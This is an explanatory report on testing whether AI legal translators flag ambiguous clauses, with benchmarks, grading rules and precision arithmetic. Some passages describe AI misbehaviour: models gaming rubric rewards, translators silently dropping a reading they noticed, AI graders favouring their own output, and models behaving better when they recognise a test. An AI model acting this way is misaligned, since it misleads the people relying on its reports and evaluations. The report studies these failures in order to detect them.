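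The model could also learn only the easy cases. It might flag every list followed by "approved by" and still miss "the landlord" after a sale. In the *Autorubric* experiment, style and format improved most, while some rules about content and facts remained unmet. The survey of rubric-guided training describes gaming the reward as overfitting to brittle rules. Developers can give more weight to difficult ambiguities and leave some types out of training to test whether the model still finds them. Li and colleagues offer limited evidence that the skill carries over. On the general-knowledge questions, their model asked about words with several meanings and unclear time periods, not just for more context.

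Flags may also disappear in long documents. If a grader gives a forty-page lease a single score, a missed flag barely lowers it, and a shorter translation may score higher. Responses became a third shorter on average during the *Autorubric* training. Shorter responses may be better in a chatbot, but a translator can easily shorten its output by leaving out notes. Scoring each clause separately would make each missed flag affect the score more. Li and colleagues' method supports this indirectly, because it rewards the particular question that helped as well as the conversation as a whole.

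Their prompts were limited to 6,144 tokens (word fragments), much shorter than many commercial leases, so their results do not show whether the habit persists in a full document. Developers should place the contrasting passages at different points in complete leases, sometimes with the sentence that settles a passage's meaning thirty pages away from it. They can also have the model check one clause at a time, with the whole lease available, so that it does not miss ambiguities while producing a long translation.

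## How to check that a translator flags what it should

A law firm choosing an AI translator, or a developer who has just trained one, needs a test that the translator will fail if it silently resolves ambiguity. Ordinary quality scores are a poor test because they usually give a whole translation one number, which a missed flag barely changes.

The scores are also imprecise. The Chinese company Tencent asked ten annotators to score 651 translations from 0 to 100 for *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on its translation models. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of about 16 points, which would hide the effect of one missing note. AI graders can be more consistent, but *Watching the Watchers* (2024) found that some typically gave only 85, 90, 95 or 100.

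Scores that compare a translation with a reference penalise added notes. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* points out that a single reference records only one translator's choice. A translation that silently makes the same choice can therefore get full marks.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) created the Last Translation Benchmark to expose errors that don't show up in general scores. Its first release, in September 2026, has 3,456 examples, mostly short texts, in 109 languages. Each example comes with a correct human translation and one or more verification rules. An AI model, the "verifier", marks a translation "pass" or "fail" on each rule, and the translation succeeds if it passes them all.

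The nurses in the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" must be men, because only men can hold that record. The Czech word "sestra" means a female nurse, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it in their translations.

Contributors looked for examples that current models fail. A website showed them up to ten machine translations of each text. At most two of these could pass the rules, and the contributor's own translation had to pass. Another contributor reviewed the example. The researchers then tested 29 models on 911 text examples, which they chose mainly for difficulty and variety. General AI judges also scored the translations from 0 to 100 without seeing the rules. The ranges in the table come from using six models as verifier and judge.

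| Translator | Passed every rule | General judges' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 90–100% | 62–91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37–44% | 72–95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28–36% | 76–90 |
| Google Translate | 1–4% | 48–67 |

All six judges scored Gemini 3.1 Pro above the human translators, although most of its translations broke at least one rule. Annotators fluent in both languages preferred the human translations. On a sample of 317 examples, they gave the human translations an average of 81 and Gemini's 77 before seeing the rules, and 91 and 68 after seeing them. The same contributors wrote the human translations and the rules, which gives those translations an advantage, but the annotators preferred them even before seeing the rules.

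Contributors chose examples that most models fail, so a pass rate of about 40% does not mean that Gemini mistranslates 60% of ordinary text. The September results also leave out newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which may do much better, particularly since the examples were selected to defeat older models. In the tests for *Hy-MT3*, a general AI grader gave all three average scores between 89.9 and 92.1 for general translation, so that score barely separates them.

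### An ambiguity that most models removed

The benchmark includes the Latin oracle "Ibis redibis nunquam in bello morieris". Word for word, this is "you will go, you will return, never, in war, you will perish". The person will return and not die in the war if "never" goes with "you will perish", but will die there if it goes with "you will return". In the tenant clause, it is similarly unclear which words "approved by the landlord" goes with.

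The verification rule requires the German to leave both outcomes open. Most models wrote "Du wirst gehen, du wirst zurückkehren, niemals wirst du im Krieg sterben", which can only mean a safe return. The human translation, "Du wirst gehen zurückkehren niemals sterben im Krieg", allows both readings because it has no commas. It is also clumsy German, so a judge that rewards natural wording could easily score the unambiguous translation higher.

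The oracle is an exception in this collection because contributors are told not to submit ambiguous texts. Under the guidelines, "We looked for a match" is acceptable only if the context shows whether the speaker wants a fire or a game. The models were also instructed to output only the translation, so adding even a good flag would have broken their instructions. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about flagging, but its passage-specific rules are a good template for a test of flagging.

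### Failing to notice and being unable to translate

Zouhar and colleagues also let models see the human-written rules before translating, which raised average success from 7.3% to 89.8%. When the models wrote their own rules first, success rose only to 13.0%. Two automatic quality metrics fell slightly when the models had the human-written rules, even though the success rate was much higher.

This suggests that models can often translate a passage well without noticing what makes it difficult. A model that silently writes "approuvés" might write an excellent flag if somebody pointed out the second reading.

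But some rules include the answer. If a rule says that "babka" means a pastry, a correct translation shows only that the model can follow the rule. Other rules leave more for the model to work out. The oracle's rule reveals the ambiguity but not how to preserve it in German, and a rule requiring a creative pun doesn't supply one. The 89.8% figure mixes both kinds, so it probably overstates how often noticing was the only problem.

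A legal test can separate these problems by giving the model the same passage three times, in separate conversations.

1. Ask for the translation without a hint.
2. Say that clause 7.2 may be ambiguous.
3. Give both readings of clause 7.2.

A model that fails without a hint but succeeds with the second request has trouble detecting ambiguity. If it succeeds only when given both readings, it has trouble identifying them. If it fails even then, it cannot turn the readings into a usable flag.

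Rules also make AI grading fairer. Models tend to favour their own translations, and Zouhar and colleagues measured this by comparing where each model ranked itself with where other models ranked it. Gemma 4 ranked itself higher than the others did by 27.7% of the length of the ranking as a general judge, and by 9.0% with verification rules. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the gap fell from 14.7% to 8.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked itself lower than the other models did under both methods. A rule also gives the grader information that the translator lacked. A model that missed the second reading of the tenant clause would probably miss it again as a general judge, but it can check for that reading if the rule describes it.

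### A test for legal flagging

The tester should ask the model to translate a clause, not ask it whether the clause is ambiguous. Mo and colleagues argue that direct questions are not enough to establish whether a model perceives an ambiguity, and a translator's users will rarely ask them. The tester should also tell the model what the translation is for. For example, the tester could say that both parties will sign the French lease and that the translator can send notes to their lawyers in a separate file.

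| Passage | Correct behaviour | Sample verification rule |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant clause, on a standard form that fixes the nouns and requires a one-word participle | Choose a reading provisionally and flag the clause | A note says that the tenant may have to pay either for all works or only for approved works. |
| The tenant clause, with this sentence elsewhere: "No works are at the tenant's expense unless the landlord has approved them." | Write "approuvés" without a flag | No note presents the clause as having two readings. |
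| The tenant clause, with no limit on the French wording | Carry both readings across | The French can mean that the tenant pays for all works, and can also mean that he pays only for approved works. |
| "The tenant shall report damage within a reasonable time." | Write "dans un délai raisonnable" without a flag | The French does not set a fixed period. |

Three of the passages contain the same English clause, so a model cannot pass by memorising one response to it. When the French preserves both readings, a flag is optional for this use, and the grader should neither reward nor penalise it. The test passages should also be worded differently from any contrasting passages the developer used in training.

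Most passages need more than one rule. The lease with the extra sentence also needs a rule requiring the French to limit payment to approved works, and the "reasonable time" passage needs one forbidding a note that offers two readings. The Last Translation Benchmark asks contributors to check only one issue per rule, which makes it easier to see why a translation failed.

Graders also need different instructions for ambiguous and clear passages. *FairQE* (2026), a system for grading translations, does this with gender. If the source leaves a person's gender open, the grader must not mark down a translation for using the masculine or the feminine. If the source specifies the gender, the grader must record the wrong form as an error. In the legal test, "approuvés" and "approuvées" are equally acceptable on the standard form if they come with a good flag, but only "approuvés" is correct when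 the extra sentence settles the meaning.

A grader can seem fair on ambiguous passages because it fails to distinguish between gendered forms. In *Watching the Watchers*, a grader based on the small model Mistral 7B showed little gender bias, but it gave many tied scores and often failed to score the correct gender higher when the source specified one. The developer should therefore test the grader on both ambiguous and unambiguous passages before relying on it.

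The rules have to check what a flag contains. *Index-Translate* (2026) describes translation models that sometimes added "[1]" to a sentence with no note attached. A rule that required only a footnote marker would accept such a sentence. Before using a rule, the test's author should confirm that it accepts a good flag and rejects a silent translation, a general disclaimer and an empty footnote.

AI models can suggest rules, but a lawyer who knows both languages should check them. The benchmark's reviewers typically rejected AI-written rules for being too generic or missing the main difficulty. Rules can also be so strict that they would penalise good translators. In *VerifierBench* (2026), which concerns AI agents, not translation, GPT-6 Astra wrote checking programs that rejected 545 of 1,566 correct test cases.

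A test for French will not work unchanged in other languages. Zouhar and colleagues had a model adapt 100 of their examples to five new target languages. About half of the results passed the automatic checks, and human reviewers accepted 64% of those. Examples that depended on the grammar of the original target language adapted badly. For instance, if the new language has no gender agreement, the standard form may not force a choice in the tenant clause, and the translator should carry both readings across.

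### Recall, precision and false alarms

Three figures describe how well a translator flags.

- Recall is the share of material ambiguities needing a flag that the translator flags correctly.
- Precision is the share of the translator's flags that are correct.
- The false alarm rate is the share of clauses needing no flag that the translator flags anyway.

Suppose a set of leases has 1,000 clauses, and 20 of them contain material ambiguities that need a flag. A translator has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

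- True flags: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- False flags: 980 × 0.05 = 49
- Precision: 18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

Almost three-quarters of the flags are wrong, which is likely to cause alert fatigue. Reducing this translator's false alarm rate to 0.5% would leave about 5 false flags and raise precision to about 79%. Finding the last two ambiguities would bring recall to 100%, but would raise precision only to 29% if the false alarm rate stayed the same.

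A test with equal numbers of ambiguous and clear clauses hides the problem. With 100 of each, the same translator would produce 90 true flags and 5 false ones, a precision of 95%. A law firm should therefore ask for the recall and the false alarm rate, then calculate precision using the share of ambiguous clauses in its own documents.

Overall accuracy is even more misleading. A translator that never flags anything is right on 980 of the 1,000 clauses, or 98%. The translator that finds 18 of the 20 ambiguities is right on 949, or 95%.

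High recall can also come from flagging almost everything. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) planted flaws in US contracts and asked models whether each contract contained one. For ambiguity in one collection of commercial contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of about 92% and a precision of 49%. About half the contracts were unaltered originals, and the published figures imply that the model reported a flaw in about 95% of those too. Some originals may have had unrecorded flaws, but the model did not distinguish the originals from the altered versions. Today's models are much stronger than the four in this study, but a seller can still advertise high recall without mentioning false alarms.

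A small test gives imprecise results. Flagging 18 of 20 ambiguities is consistent with a true recall of about 70% to 97%. Flagging 90 of 100 narrows the range to about 83% to 94%. A tester needs about 600 clear clauses with no false flags to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.5%.

Recall also counts every material ambiguity equally. A translator that misses two clauses worth €500 each has the same recall as one that misses two worth €40,000 each, so the results should list the missed clauses and the money at stake in each.

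### Checks in use

A firm can test a translator by planting known ambiguities in copies of its own leases, but should never do so in a document that a client will sign. Reviewers must also check whether the translator has silently resolved a planted ambiguity by tidying up the text without a note. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) reports that leading models sometimes repaired inconsistencies in the source when translating test questions.

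Planting ambiguities measures recall only for the kinds that testers thought to plant. It also measures false alarms poorly unless a lawyer reviews the unexpected flags, because the original lease may already contain real ambiguities.

Another check uses two lawyers. One reads only the English lease, and the other reads only the French lease and the translator's notes. Both answer the same questions, such as whether the tenant pays for a boiler that the landlord did not approve, and give every answer that the text allows. If the English reader answers "yes or no, depending on the reading" and the French reader answers only "no", the translator has probably dropped a reading without flagging it. Each lawyer should also list any other doubtful clauses, so that the check can catch ambiguities the prepared questions miss.

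The lawyers can find ambiguities that nobody planted, but not those that both of them miss. Their answers may also differ because of their legal training rather than the translation. *Let Me Clarify* notes that people can disagree even about examples that seem well defined, so a second pair of lawyers should read any clause on which the first pair disagree. The cost will usually limit this check to a sample of documents.

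If the developer can see the translator's reasoning trace, a second model can compare the trace with the translator's notes. If the trace sets out both readings of the tenant clause but the translation has "approuvés" with no note, that is strong evidence that the translator found a material ambiguity and did not report it. A trace with only one reading does not show that the translator considered only one, because traces are often incomplete. Training a model to make its traces and notes agree might teach it to leave the second reading out of both.

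The firm should repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model or anyone changes the instructions. Even adding "output only the translation" could suppress flags. Since models can respond differently to the same request, the tester should run each passage several times and compare the old and new results passage by passage. A fall from 90 out of 100 flags to 86 could easily be chance, but losing every flag on one type of ambiguity probably is not.

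Retesting with the same passages can't show whether the translator has improved in general or only on those passages. A developer who has seen them may adjust the model until it passes. The firm should keep some passages private and regularly write new ones.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may flag ambiguity more carefully in a test than in ordinary work if it recognises the test. A two-page lease with ten ambiguous clauses, for example, looks artificial. Neither a high score nor a reasoning trace that never mentions a test can rule out this difference in behaviour.

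The firm can make the translator less likely to recognise a test by planting one ambiguity in an otherwise ordinary forty-page lease and submitting the lease in the same way as client work. It can then compare the results with lawyers' reviews of real jobs. If the translator flags 90% of the planted ambiguities but only half of those that the lawyers find in real leases, it may be recognising the tests, or the planted ambiguities may be easier to find.

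To find out why the translator missed ambiguities in real leases, the lawyers can take the ambiguous clauses, remove the clients' details and run them several times, both as tests and as ordinary jobs. If the translator flags them mainly in the tests, it is probably responding to the test setting. If it misses them about equally often in both, the planted ambiguities were probably too easy to spot.
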